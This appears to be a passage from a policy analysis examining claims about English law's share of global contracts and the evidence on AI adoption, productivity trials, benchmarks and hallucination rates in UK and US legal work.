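The *2010 International Arbitration Survey*, by the School of International Arbitration at Queen Mary University of London, collected 136 questionnaires from companies' senior lawyers. Forty per cent of respondents used English law most frequently, and 17 per cent used New York law. The survey was about arbitration, in which the parties to a dispute take it to a private tribunal instead of a court. By 2014, the university's *School of Law research referenced in The Economist* described the finding more loosely, as 40 per cent who "most frequently did business" under English law.

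The percentage of companies that use English law more than any other doesn't determine the percentage of contracts it governs. Suppose ten companies sign the same number of contracts, and four of them use English law most. If those four use it for 30 per cent of their contracts and the other six for 5 per cent, English law governs 15 per cent of the total. If the four use it for all their contracts and the other six for 45 per cent, it governs 67 per cent. In both cases, a survey would find that 40 per cent of the companies use English law most.

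In 2020 TheCityUK stated that English law governed 40 per cent of global corporate arbitrations. In 2021 research for LegalUK, a group that promotes English law, gave the same share for 2019, according to Howard Kennedy's *LegalUK launches with new research*. *London calling?* (2021), a law firm's summary of that research, gives the figure as 40 per cent of "all governing law in corporate arbitrations". The Ministry of Justice also applies the 40 per cent figure to arbitrations in a brochure promoting British legal services abroad.

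TheCityUK published the version closest to Sackman's in 2025. It wrote, without a reference, that parties use English law for about 40 per cent of the world's cross-border business and financial transactions. In the next paragraph it gave the 40 per cent of arbitrations as a separate fact, citing LegalUK. The Law Society's *Global position of English law in 2025* (2025) also gives a figure of around 40 per cent for global business and financial transactions. The Law Society did not measure the share either, since Wedlake Bell's *Making a good deal better* (2025) describes the figure as research that the Law Society quoted.

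The 40 per cent figure has therefore been given as a share of lawyers, then of arbitrations, then of transactions. All three versions may come from the 2010 survey, but the matching number doesn't prove it, and someone may have estimated the share of transactions separately. Until a source for such an estimate is found, the figure for transactions is best treated as an industry estimate of unknown origin.

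Even for arbitrations, 40 per cent is hard to reconcile with the records of individual institutions. The Law Society found that English law governed 78 per cent of cases at the London Court of International Arbitration in 2024. At the International Chamber of Commerce, whose arbitration court has a more international base, English law governed only 15 per cent of cases, according to Kingsley Napley's *The International Data Insights Report* (2025). It was still the most popular choice there, followed by Swiss law at 7.2 per cent. A worldwide share could fall almost anywhere between 15 and 78 per cent, depending on which institutions one includes and whether one counts the many shipping disputes that go to arbitration in London. Arbitrations are also a poor sample of contracts, because most contracts never lead to a dispute.

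The broader claim that English law is unusually popular has better support. Wood (2019) wrote in *Why English law?* that English and New York law together have "a very large share" of big international contracts. In 2019 the Singapore Academy of Law surveyed more than 600 lawyers who worked on cross-border deals in Asia. English law was the most frequent choice for 43 per cent of them, Singapore law for 29 per cent and New York law for 8 per cent. These figures again count people, but they concern transactions and come from an organisation with no obvious reason to favour London.

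Sackman's "trillions of pounds" is also fair, though the derivatives figure needs qualifying. LegalUK's research credited English law with €661.5tn of derivatives in 2018, $11.6tn of metals trading in 2020 and £250bn of mergers and acquisitions in 2019. The derivatives figure is far larger than the world's annual output because it adds up the sums used to calculate the parties' payments, and most of those sums never change hands.

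All this weakens, in practice, one part of the minister's case, her warning to City lawyers that AI drafting tools might steer contracts towards the law of Britain's competitors. To detect such a shift, someone would need to measure what share of new contracts use English law now, then measure it again later in the same way. The 40 per cent figure can't serve as the baseline, so a slow loss could go on for years without anyone noticing.

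### What Hook Tangaza found about an open market

Hook Tangaza's study for the ministry contains a fuller version of the economic argument behind Sackman's speeches, which is that Britain's legal sector prospered because governments let more people compete in it. Foreign firms can open offices in London, people who are not lawyers can own law firms, and unregulated businesses can sell legal advice. About 200 foreign law firms have offices in the UK, and around 55 per cent of those offices have chosen to be regulated as English and Welsh firms so that they can offer English legal services. UK firms have an estimated 500 offices in 50 countries.

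The study combines official statistics, a history of reforms and comparisons between countries. The comparisons use an OECD index of restrictions on legal services, including limits on foreign ownership, obstacles to foreign lawyers who want to requalify, and professional monopolies. Incomes per person tend to be higher in countries with fewer restrictions and in those with better scores for the rule of law.

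In her foreword, Sackman calls the findings a "compelling case" that a liberal legal market is fundamental to prosperity. The comparisons are too weak to support that claim, because rich countries may be more willing to open their legal markets, or good government may produce both open markets and high incomes. Hook Tangaza also attributes the sector's growth from the mid-1980s to about 2020 largely to the liberalisation of finance and telecommunications, which created work for lawyers, with legal reform playing a supporting role. A better test would compare how the sector changed after a particular reform with how a similar profession changed without one.

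Hook Tangaza states in its study that legal services have grown by over 200 per cent in real terms since the late 1990s, against 157 per cent for the whole economy. Growth of 157 per cent in 25 years would be almost 4 per cent a year after inflation, which Britain did not achieve over a period that included the financial crisis and the pandemic. At 2 per cent a year, the economy would have grown by 64 per cent. Most likely, the economy reached 157 per cent of its original size, in which case it grew by 57 per cent and legal services roughly doubled instead of tripling. On either reading, legal services grew faster than the economy.

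The study's most useful point about AI is that a lightly regulated market leaves room for new kinds of business. Hook Tangaza counts more than 370 lawtech companies in the UK, with £1.7bn of investment, and reports that Britain hosted nearly a quarter of the world's known legal start-ups in 2022. Using figures from LawtechUK, it expects investment to reach £2.2bn by 2026. If that is a running total, reaching it would require about £250m a year, but TheCityUK's figure for 2024 was £139.6m. These figures measure the supply of tools, not how often UK lawyers use them or how much the companies sell abroad.

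To encourage more lawtech for consumers, Hook Tangaza recommends reconsidering which legal activities the law reserves to authorised people. It also wants countries to recognise one another's lawtech businesses, as trade agreements already help law firms to operate abroad. Both ideas go further than the appeal to confidence made in City AM, because they would change what companies may sell.

### How many lawyers use AI

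British businesses as a whole were using AI at about the same rate as American and European ones in mid-2025, according to figures Bellon and colleagues collected for the IMF. Surveys of lawyers put their use of AI anywhere from 2 per cent to more than 80 per cent, mostly because the surveys' questions differ.

In a 2024 survey reported by Strategy&, PwC asked 62 of the UK's hundred largest law firms, "To what extent has your firm trialled the usage of tools like ChatGPT / Harvey?" Harvey is an AI product for lawyers. Each firm's answer placed it at one of six stages, from no action to making money from the gains. The rate of "adoption" varies widely depending on the earliest stage counted as adoption.

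| What counts as adoption | Share of the 62 firms |
|---|---|
| Any action, including staff training | 92 per cent |
| At least a trial in a few functions | 86 per cent |
| At least a trial across all functions | 44 per cent |
| AI in use, with productivity gains | 21 per cent |
| Productivity gains turned into money | 2 per cent |

Nearly nine in ten of the large firms surveyed were at least trying AI in 2024, but only one of the 62 (2 per cent) had made money from it. The fourth row matters most for Sackman's argument, because a firm that has put AI into its work and seen results has begun the reorganisation that economists expect to bring gains later. Most of the firms had not reached that point.

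The share of firms benefiting from AI has probably risen since. PwC's *Resilience and recalibration* (2025), based on the next year's survey, reports that over half of the 50 largest firms were seeing financial and productivity benefits from AI. The two results are not directly comparable, because the second covers only the 50 largest of the 100 firms and does not separate productivity from profit. Even so, the change of group alone probably doesn't explain a rise from about a fifth to more than half.

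On average, firms in the 2024 survey believed AI could save 11 per cent of chargeable hours, and just over half expected 10 per cent or less. Strategy& values the saving at about £4bn across the market. That is close to the result of the worked example, in which AI made the sector 10 per cent more efficient. The agreement is reassuring about the scale but is not independent proof, because the firms were estimating the effect of tools that many of them had only begun to try.

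The Solicitors Regulation Authority's *In the news* reports an AI adoption rate of 14 per cent among sole practitioners and small firms, much lower than among large firms. The regulator added that these smaller firms were keen on AI but needed more information to use it safely. This supports Sackman's emphasis on confidence better than any of the evidence from large firms, and it suggests that independent advice about which products work would be an inexpensive remedy.

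The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts set up by the government-backed LawtechUK panel, has reported that AI adoption among UK legal practitioners rose from 11 to 61 per cent in three years. BCL Legal's *Latest trends in legal firms adoption of AI* cites this alongside a LexisNexis survey from September 2024, in which 82 per cent of UK lawyers were using generative AI or planning to. LexisNexis sells research tools to lawyers, including AI tools, and benefits when they believe that everyone else is buying them. Its 82 per cent also combines lawyers who used generative AI with those who only planned to. The figure suggests that few lawyers had ruled AI out, but it is weak evidence of how many had changed the way they worked.

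The 14 and 61 per cent figures can both be right, partly because the first is a share of firms and the second a share of lawyers. A hypothetical market might have 100 small firms with two lawyers each and ten large firms with 200 each. If 14 of the small firms and all ten large ones use AI, the adoption rate is 22 per cent of firms, but 92 per cent of lawyers work at a firm that uses it. If only half of the lawyers at those firms use it themselves, the rate for individuals is 46 per cent. For a minister concerned with the country's output, the rate among lawyers matters most, while the rate among small firms is more useful for judging whether a family in a small town can find a solicitor with modern tools.

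Figures also vary greatly with how often lawyers must use AI to be counted. If an AI assistant came with its office software, a hypothetical firm of 100 lawyers could report on the same day that 100 per cent had access to it, 70 per cent had ever used it, 40 per cent had used it in the past month and 25 per cent used it every week. Sackman's figure for Singapore, three quarters of lawyers, measures access. Asking lawyers "On how many of the last five working days did you use generative AI on a client's matter?" would give her much more information, and the answers would be comparable between countries.

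### Confidence among firms, clients and the public

Law firms can become more confident in AI while becoming less confident about its effect on their income. In its 2024 survey, PwC asked firms what the biggest effect of generative AI would be if lawyers adopted it widely. Five of the six respondents from the top ten firms expected to do more work for the same clients. Among the 14 respondents ranked 11th to 25th, 11 expected damage to revenue or margins, most often because clients would demand lower prices. The groups were so small that one or two different answers would have changed the percentages a lot. However, Strategy& found the same worry about prices among smaller firms and noted that it had grown over the previous year.

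By 2025 PwC was reporting that AI adoption was accelerating and that worry about falling fees was growing. This does not fit well with the idea that businesses must gain confidence before they will use AI. Large law firms seem to be adopting it while becoming less sure that they will profit, presumably because they expect to lose clients otherwise. Reassurance from ministers would do little to change that. It could matter more for small firms, which say they lack information.

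The Solicitors Regulation Authority reports a poll of more than 4,000 people in the UK and the United States. Thirty per cent would let a "robot lawyer", an AI system acting alone, represent them in a legal matter. When the pollsters asked what would encourage people to use AI in legal services, 47 per cent mentioned lower cost.

The poll measures willingness, and people may use AI more or less than their answers suggest. Someone who rejects an AI lawyer in a poll may still ask a chatbot whether a landlord can keep a deposit, and may not think of that as using a legal service. The poll also combines two countries with different courts and legal costs, so 30 per cent is not a British figure. Representation by AI alone is an extreme case, and many people who would refuse it might accept a solicitor who uses AI and checks the result.

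A person who can't afford a lawyer is comparing AI with no help, and may reasonably accept a less reliable service than a company with a large legal budget would. But a low price encourages people to try a tool even though, without legal training, they can't easily tell whether its advice is right. To justify their trust, a service would need to publish how often its answers on ordinary problems, such as debts and evictions, are correct, and state who compensates customers for wrong answers.

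*Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (Jones, 2026) reports a Cambridge academic's review, which found that people who assess AI in the justice system measure only its operational efficiency, not whether it helps anyone with a legal problem. A tool that answers 10,000 questions a month would count as efficient even if half the people who asked them went on to miss a deadline. Sackman promises the public faster justice and new services, but the measures now in use could show the speed without showing whether people got what the law entitled them to.

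### Whether countries that use more AI grow faster

None of these surveys links a country's use of AI to its economic growth, and the available comparisons offer little evidence of a simple link. In Bellon and colleagues' figures, the United States and the EU were only one percentage point apart in business use of AI, although the American economy has grown considerably faster in recent years. These rates don't explain the difference in growth, but they can't rule out an effect because they don't measure how intensively businesses use AI.

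Hyde's study of English law plots growth per person from 2010 to 2019 against the quality of legal institutions in 15 economies, including Singapore and England and Wales. Those with better rankings tended to grow faster. Hyde says the charts should only complement other research, because the period is short and the World Bank changed its ranking method partway through. With only 15 economies, two or three unusual ones can also create most of a pattern. A chart of AI adoption against growth would have the same problem and cover an even shorter period.

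If someone drew that chart and found a strong correlation, it could mean that AI raises growth, that businesses in growing economies have more money to spend on AI, or that countries with large technology industries have both high adoption and high growth. The timing would also be hard to interpret, since the J-curve implies that the most serious adopters might look worse at first.

National growth figures can't show the effect of AI in legal services. The sector is 1.5 per cent of the economy, and the worked example put its contribution at about a hundredth of a percentage point of growth a year, less than the routine revisions to GDP. An effect that small could show up only inside the sector, for instance if a firm gave AI to some of its offices six months before the others and compared the cost, speed and quality of their work.

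## Experiments and tests of AI on legal work

Researchers have made comparisons of that kind, though mostly with American law students rather than people working in law firms. In a randomised trial, researchers decide at random who gets the AI, which matters because lawyers who choose to use it may already be quicker than their colleagues or have simpler work. A survey that finds them faster can't show that AI is the reason.

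### The first trial, with GPT-4

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describe the first randomised trial of AI help with legal analysis, which they ran at the University of Minnesota in the summer of 2023. The 59 law students who completed it watched about two hours of training videos on GPT-4, then the most advanced general-purpose AI available, before doing four tasks that a junior lawyer might get: drafting a complaint (the document that starts a lawsuit), a house-painting contract, a page of an employee handbook, and a memo advising a client whether a product needed an allergen warning.

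The researchers randomly divided the students into two groups. One group used GPT-4 for the complaint and the contract and did the other two tasks without AI, while the other group did the reverse. All the students received the same flat payment, so nobody earned more by working slowly. The researchers told them to imagine a client who was concerned about cost, and to stop once they would be comfortable handing the work to a supervisor.

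The students timed their own work. The researchers graded it without knowing who had written it, how long it had taken or whether the student had used AI. One person marked all the answers to a given task against a fixed list of criteria, so a harsh marker would have affected both groups equally.

| Task | Minutes without GPT-4 | Minutes with GPT-4 | Change in time | Change in grade (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
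| Complaint | 161 | 122 | −24% | +0.17 |
| Contract | 70 | 48 | −32% | +0.24 |
| Employee handbook | 37 | 29 | −21% | +0.07 |
| Client memo | 244 | 216 | −12% | −0.07 |

GPT-4 made the students faster on every task but hardly improved the quality of their work. Only the contract grades rose by a statistically significant amount, about two thirds of the gap between a B and a B+. The average total time for the four tasks fell from 512 minutes to 415, a saving of 19 per cent. The saving was larger on three of the tasks but smaller on the memo, which took nearly half the total time. A firm whose lawyers mostly write long advice would therefore save less than one that mostly drafts standard contracts.

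On the two drafting tasks where GPT-4 helped most, the weakest students gained far more than the strongest. Choi and Schwarcz (2023), in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, had already found a similar pattern in law exams, where GPT-4's effect depended heavily on the student's initial ability. It raised scores on simple multiple-choice questions but not on complex essays.

The trial is now mainly of historical interest because GPT-4 is several generations old. It was also small, and 22 of the original participants dropped out and were replaced.

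### A reasoning model against a retrieval tool

In October 2024 a larger team, again including Schwarcz, tested two newer kinds of AI. One was o1-preview, an early "reasoning model" from OpenAI, which works through a problem in steps before answering. The other was Vincent AI, a legal product from vLex that looks up legal sources before answering, a method called retrieval. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results, but the fullest figures come from a March 2025 draft, which LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) summarised.

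The draft covered 127 students at the universities of Minnesota and Michigan. *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*, by Clio, which now sells Vincent, gives 137 for the published version. Working lawyers helped devise the six tasks, which included a client email, a contract, a legal memo and the analysis of a complaint, according to Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan's law magazine. Three groups rotated through the tools, so each student did two tasks with o1-preview, two with Vincent and two without AI.

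Law professors scored the work from 1 to 7 on accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism, and the students again reported their own time. *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (Barry and colleagues, 2024) sets out this design in a public register of trials. The researchers registered it in December, about six weeks after the students had finished. Registering a trial before it starts better protects against researchers choosing measures to suit the results.

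| Measure | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, on four of the six tasks | 10 to 28% higher | 8 to 15% higher |
| Time, on five of the six tasks | 12 to 28% less | 14 to 37% less |
| Productivity | 34 to 140% higher | 38 to 115% higher |
| Hallucinations in the finished work | 11 | 3 |

Unlike GPT-4, both tools clearly improved the quality of the work, mainly its clarity, organisation and professionalism. In three tasks, o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis. The evidence that either tool made the work more accurate was mixed. This matters to clients because a wrong answer does as much damage when it is well organised, and may be harder to spot. Neither tool improved work on a confidentiality agreement, the only task about a business deal, and deals are a large part of what City firms do.

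The published version reports productivity gains of 50 to 130 per cent in five of the six tasks. These figures are easy to misread because the researchers defined productivity as the quality score divided by the number of minutes. If a student's score rises from 4 to 5 and the time falls from 60 minutes to 45, the student has saved 25 per cent of the time, but productivity has risen by 67 per cent. The measure can also favour poor work done quickly, since a memo that scores 2 after ten minutes counts as twice as productive as one that scores 6 after an hour.

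The productivity figures are also higher than the averages for quality and time would suggest. Even if o1-preview's largest improvement in quality had come on the same task as its largest time saving, the combined gain would be 78 per cent, well short of the reported 140 per cent. This is probably because the researchers averaged each student's score per minute, which gives a lot of weight to anyone who finished very quickly. The time figures are more useful for estimating what AI could save a law firm.

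Two American law firms and the two universities paid for the research. OpenAI and vLex gave the students free access to their products but no money, according to the funding statement of Schwarcz and colleagues.

### Trials published in 2026

A third Minnesota trial, published in April 2026, tested whether using AI makes people worse at thinking for themselves. Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Schwarcz recruited about 100 law students and gave them Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, written by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study, describes the four stages:

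1. The students had 75 minutes to combine five legal sources into a summary of an unfamiliar rule. Only one group could use AI.
2. Everyone answered six multiple-choice questions about the rule in ten minutes, without AI or the sources.
3. Everyone had an hour to apply the rule to a client's problem, using their own summary but no AI.
4. Everyone had 20 minutes to revise that advice with AI.

According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, students with AI wrote summaries that were 50 to 70 per cent better and finished them sooner. They also did better at the third stage, when nobody had AI, probably because they worked from a better summary. Early use of AI did not weaken the students' understanding, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

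In the final stage, weaker drafts often improved, but some of the stronger ones got worse after students added the AI's revisions. A firm that tells all its lawyers to run their finished work through AI could therefore raise the average quality of its work while making its best work worse. The trial lasted only a few hours, so it can't settle the concern that Murali Pillai raised in Singapore about young lawyers who never learn to do the work by hand.

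The other 2026 trial is closer to the work of a court. A default judgment is a ruling against a defendant who has not responded to a claim. In Los Angeles, only 6 per cent of defendants in debt cases respond, so mistakes in the creditor's paperwork often go unchallenged. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that court staff spend an average of four minutes checking each case against more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had given judgment. In 4 per cent they found defects that should have prevented judgment, and in 10 per cent they found inconsistencies that should have reduced the sum.

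Researchers built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that gave a verdict on each requirement and showed the passage it relied on. They then trained 66 law students and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. The researchers compared the students' decisions with answers that other law students had chosen by majority vote.

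The students with AI were 25.9 per cent faster and 6.0 per cent more accurate. The unaided students were already right about 88 per cent of the time, so the error rate fell by close to half, from about 12 per cent to 6 per cent. The gains were largest where a reviewer had to search many pages for one fact, such as the date of the last payment.

The assistant working alone was nearly as accurate as the students who used it. Those students scored one to three percentage points higher than the assistant on six of the seven requirements and two points lower on the seventh, but these differences may be due to chance. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that students without AI avoided. For factual checks like these, the main reason to keep a person involved seems to be responsibility, since the gain in accuracy is small at best.

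Across these trials, the quality gains have grown since 2023, but the time savings have not. The savings were 12 to 32 per cent with GPT-4, 12 to 37 per cent with the two tools of 2024, and 26 per cent in the default judgment trial, though the tasks differ too much for a strict comparison. As long as a person does the work, the time they need to read a case file and decide what to do may limit the saving, however good the model is. The 25 per cent assumed in the estimate of a £4bn national gain is in line with all three sets of results, before any allowance for a supervisor's checks.

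### Why looking up sources reduces hallucinations

Retrieval makes invented cases less likely because it gives the model real text to work from. Worledge and colleagues' assistant is a good example because the researchers describe each step:

1. Software converts the case file to text and splits it into pages.
2. For each legal requirement, a search picks out the four or ten pages closest in meaning to the question.
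3. The model copies out the quotations and tables that bear on the requirement.
4. Software looks for each quotation in the original file and discards any it cannot find.
5. The model writes its recommendation using only the quotations that remain, and links each one to its page.

The fourth step removes most invented quotations. It does not help if the search missed the important page, the model misinterprets a real quotation, or the collection lacks a later case that changed the law.

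In the 2024 trial, students used each tool on about 250 pieces of work, an estimate based on the draft's figure of 127 students. The 11 hallucinations with o1-preview amount to about one in every 23 pieces, and the three with Vincent to about one in every 85. Students had already edited the work when these errors were counted, so the raw output may have contained more.

Raw answers have a much worse record, at least in the past. A 2024 Stanford University test, mentioned in *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (2026), found that research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two largest legal publishers, hallucinated on between 17 and 33 per cent of questions. GPT-4 on its own did worse. The Stanford team counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that didn't support it, so most of these errors were not invented cases. The products have changed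 a great deal since, so these rates are not a reliable guide to the tools on sale in 2026.

The sources an AI tool can access limit the quality of its answers. Without access to the leading judgment, for example, it can give a well-cited answer that is wrong. In a June 2026 Law Gazette article by Goodman, Michael Kennedy of the law firm Addleshaw Goddard said the biggest risk is that AI does not have access to all the information. His firm's AI system is not linked to the main commercial databases and directs lawyers to search them separately.

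*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes work with the public defender's office in New Jersey, whose lawyers represent people who can't afford one. The paper reports that when NotebookLM, a commercial retrieval tool, answered legal questions directly, its answers were neither accurate enough nor easy enough to verify. The team instead built a search engine for the office's own past briefs, which the lawyers already trusted.

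### Tests of AI working alone

A benchmark scores a model on a fixed set of tasks without human involvement, so it is quick to repeat whenever a new model appears. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, one of the researchers behind the o1-preview trial calls this the wrong test, because what matters is whether lawyers with AI do better than similar lawyers without it. That criticism is fair for a firm choosing how to work today, but trials take a year or two to publish, and benchmarks are the only way to tell how much models have improved in the meantime.

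AI has become much better at answering short legal questions. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) reports that the best score on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning exercises, rose from about 64 per cent in early 2023 to 89 per cent in October 2026. *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with academics on contract law. Sixteen professors answered 40 questions and then judged pairs of answers without knowing which came from a colleague. According to Boing Boing's *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*, they preferred the AI answer 75 per cent of the time and flagged 3.5 per cent of AI answers as potentially misleading or harmful, compared with 12 per cent of human answers.

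A test of legal research produced a similar result. The testing company Vals AI compared ChatGPT and three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with a group of lawyers. Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* reports that all four products scored above the lawyers and within four points of one another. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis didn't take part, and vLex withdrew before publication, so the test left out the products that many lawyers use.

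Scores fall sharply when AI has to complete a whole piece of work. In May 2026 the legal AI company Harvey released a test for agents, which are AI systems that use files and software tools to carry out a job in many steps. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) explain in *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark* that each task consists of an instruction, a client's documents and a piece of work to produce, much like an assignment a large firm would give a junior lawyer. An agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion.

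The best agent passed about 7 per cent of tasks in May and 25 per cent in October, by Zhang and colleagues' account. Vals AI then ran a corrected version, with 17 impossible criteria removed, on 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) gives these results for 19 November:

| Model | Tasks passed in full | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 27.1% | $10.55 |
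| Muse Ember | 25.0% | $0.12 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | $7.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.1% | $25.46 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | $19.37 |

The test had only 120 tasks, so a score of 27 per cent has a margin of error of about eight points either way, and the order of the top few models means little. The progress between versions is clearer, as GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at less than a third of the cost.

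Gemini 4 Argon passed barely a quarter of the tasks in full but met 96.3 per cent of the individual criteria. Both figures can be true because small failure rates add up across a task's criteria. If a task has 35 criteria and a model has a 96.3 per cent chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, its chance of meeting them all is 0.963³⁵, or about 27 per cent. The best agent's work is therefore nearly complete but usually has something wrong with it, which a lawyer has to find.

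Whether this is good enough depends on the omission, but the pass rate treats a missing heading, which takes seconds to add, the same as a missed deadline, which could lose the case. Two older AI models mark the work, so some scoring errors are likely. Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the test on 120 private tasks across 24 areas of practice (*Announcing Harvey LAB-AA*, 2026). It uses the same all-or-nothing measure because it reflects the standard expected of professional work.

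AI models also fell well short of full marks on other difficult tests. On LegalReasonBench, which uses long legal problems, the best model earned 51 per cent of the marks and no model completed a case in full. The best scores on two contract tests were 58 and 50 per cent. These results were reported by Zhang and colleagues, who work for micro1, the company that makes all three tests.

All the trials used American students, and most of the benchmarks concern American law. The results for speed probably apply in England and Wales too, since summarising documents is much the same job in both places. The results for accuracy may not, because a model trained on far more American law than English law could confuse the two. The City firm Linklaters has published a test of 50 difficult questions on English law, but its 2025 results are for models that newer ones have replaced.

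Pillai said in September 2026 that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, and the technology company Scale AI had developed a benchmark of how well language models understand Singapore law. He promised a paper with the main findings "in the next few months". The benchmark is meant to help law firms and suppliers make informed choices. A regularly updated benchmark of English law would do the same for the small British firms that told their regulator they lacked information. It would also show whether AI tools favour other countries' law, as Sackman fears.

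### What checking does to the saving

Suppose a lawyer takes 10 hours to prepare a piece of advice. With AI, the draft takes 6 hours, but someone then spends 2 hours checking it for errors that the lawyer would not have made. The total is 8 hours, so checking reduces the time saved from 40 per cent to 20 per cent. If one draft in five needs another 3 hours of repair, the average rises to 8.6 hours and the saving drops to 14 per cent.

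The saving in money can disappear if a more expensive person checks the work. At £200 an hour, the junior lawyer's original 10 hours cost the firm £2,000. Six hours of the junior's time and two hours of a partner's, at £500 an hour, cost £2,200, so the work is finished sooner but costs 10 per cent more. The AI itself adds little to the cost, since even the best agent in the Vals test cost about $10 per task.

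None of the student trials measured this extra supervision. The recorded times include some checking, because the students had to check their own work, but not the review that a senior lawyer at a firm would do after the work was handed in.

Early trials at the international law firm Ashurst suggest why reading AI drafts takes time. Between November 2023 and March 2024, 411 partners, lawyers and other staff tried generative AI, which cut the time needed for the first draft of a legal briefing by 45 per cent. In a blind comparison, experts gave the AI's work between 1 and 4 out of 5 for accuracy and the human work between 3 and 4, according to City AM's *Landmark report reveals GenAI’s time-saving impact on legal work*. They recognised all the human work but mistook half of the AI's work for human work. If the worst drafts look like a colleague's work, a supervisor has to read every draft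 with care. Ashurst said that the savings depended on the content being correct, according to Legal Futures' *GenAI helps lawyers overcome ‘blank page syndrome’*. These models are long out of date, and newer ones produce fewer very bad drafts.

Contracts may be the hardest to check. David Howorth of the contract software company Avvoka, whom Goodman quotes, points out that a plausible clause can be wrong for the deal. There is no database to check it against and no opponent in court with a reason to expose the mistake, so it may stay hidden until the parties fall out years later.

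Better design can shorten the checking. The default judgment assistant saved time on a task that consisted entirely of checking, because it took the reader straight to the relevant line. Checking also takes less time when the work is repetitive. A lawyer who has used AI to sort 2,000 contracts can check a random sample of 100 to estimate the error rate for the rest, which is impossible with a single piece of advice.

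### From tasks to cases, profits and clients

A trial of AI measures one task, but a legal case involves a series of tasks, and much of the gain on one can be lost before the work is finished. This has happened in software development. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). Downloads didn't rise to match. Someone still has to review and test the extra code and decide whether to release it, and legal drafts face similar delays.

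The trials also can't show how AI affects a firm's profits, which depend on how the firm charges, how its rivals respond and whether it can fill the hours it saves. Company accounts don't settle this either. Zhang and colleagues report that revenue at the 100 largest American firms grew by 13 per cent in 2025, while hours billed at 50 of them rose by only 0.1 per cent. The researchers don't claim to know how much AI contributed to this difference. The firms had also raised their rates by about 9 per cent, and clients had been moving cheaper work elsewhere since before generative AI.

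None of these experiments measured whether real clients won, paid less or got better advice. AI as Normal Technology warns in a report on the legal industry that AI may make legal documents cheaper without helping clients get the results they want. Some early evidence comes from American federal courts. Excluding prisoners' cases, the share of civil cases in which someone had no lawyer reached 16.8 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year, after staying between 9.5 and 12.1 per cent for nearly two decades. Zhang and colleagues think AI has made it cheaper for people to write their own claims, but cite evidence that judges dismiss AI-assisted claims more often.

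## AI in use at law firms

In 2024 most large British law firms were still trying AI out, but by the end of 2026 several were giving it to everyone they employed. Addleshaw Goddard agreed in November to supply the legal AI product Harvey to more than 3,400 lawyers and business staff (Law360, *Addleshaw Goddard, Harvey Partner On Firmwide AI Adoption*). Fieldfisher is giving Legora, a Swedish competitor, to about 1,400 people (Irish Legal News, *Fieldfisher deploys Legora across its international network*). Shoosmiths chose a narrower tool, built with Microsoft, that helps its junior lawyers review contracts (Harris-Davison, *City law firm Shoosmiths launches Microsoft-led AI tool for junior lawyers*, 2026).

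Lawyers also use AI tools that their firms have not approved, and a count of licences misses this use. *The AI question law firms should answer before a client asks it* (2026), a guest post published by Legal Futures in November, says that fee-earners (the people whose time a firm bills) use AI whether or not the firm has approved a tool, and that they often choose Anthropic's Claude.

A&O Shearman, one of the largest City firms, has committed its lawyers' time as well as money to AI. Peacock (2026), in *A&O Shearman announces new AI strategy, valued at $1.1bn over five years*, reported that each practice will give 3 per cent of its time to the programme, or 54 hours a year for a lawyer who works 1,800. This time is the hidden investment behind the J-curve, though so far it is only planned. If the $1.1bn includes the value of the lawyers' time, the firm will spend less than that in cash.

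### How work passes between the tool and the lawyer

Clyde & Co, a City firm known for insurance work, has spent a year building Microsoft's Copilot assistant into its lawyers' daily work. In October 2026, Microsoft launched a legal version of Copilot with more than 20 added functions for lawyers. At the launch, Clyde & Co's chief information officer, Matt Simpkin, said that adoption at the firm was approaching 90 per cent and that every employee would get a premium licence (Ambrogi, 2026, *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*).

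Suppose a client sends its lawyer a supplier's draft contract that caps the supplier's liability at a very low sum. The lawyer opens the draft in Word and asks the legal version of Copilot to check it against a playbook, a document that sets out which terms the client will accept. Copilot works out how the clause should change, and Word enters the new wording as a tracked change, so the old text stays visible. The lawyer then accepts, rewrites or rejects each change. For a new contract, Copilot can start from a standard form that the firm has already approved. It can also go through emails and agreements to list deadlines or build a chronology of a dispute.

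Microsoft says that more than 1,800 people used an early version between April and October, generating nearly 100,000 edits and keeping about 70% of them. That is roughly 55 edits per person in six months, which a lawyer could get through in a few contracts, so the average user made light use of it. The 70% figure also covers only the changes Copilot suggested, so it doesn't measure how often Copilot overlooked a dangerous clause.

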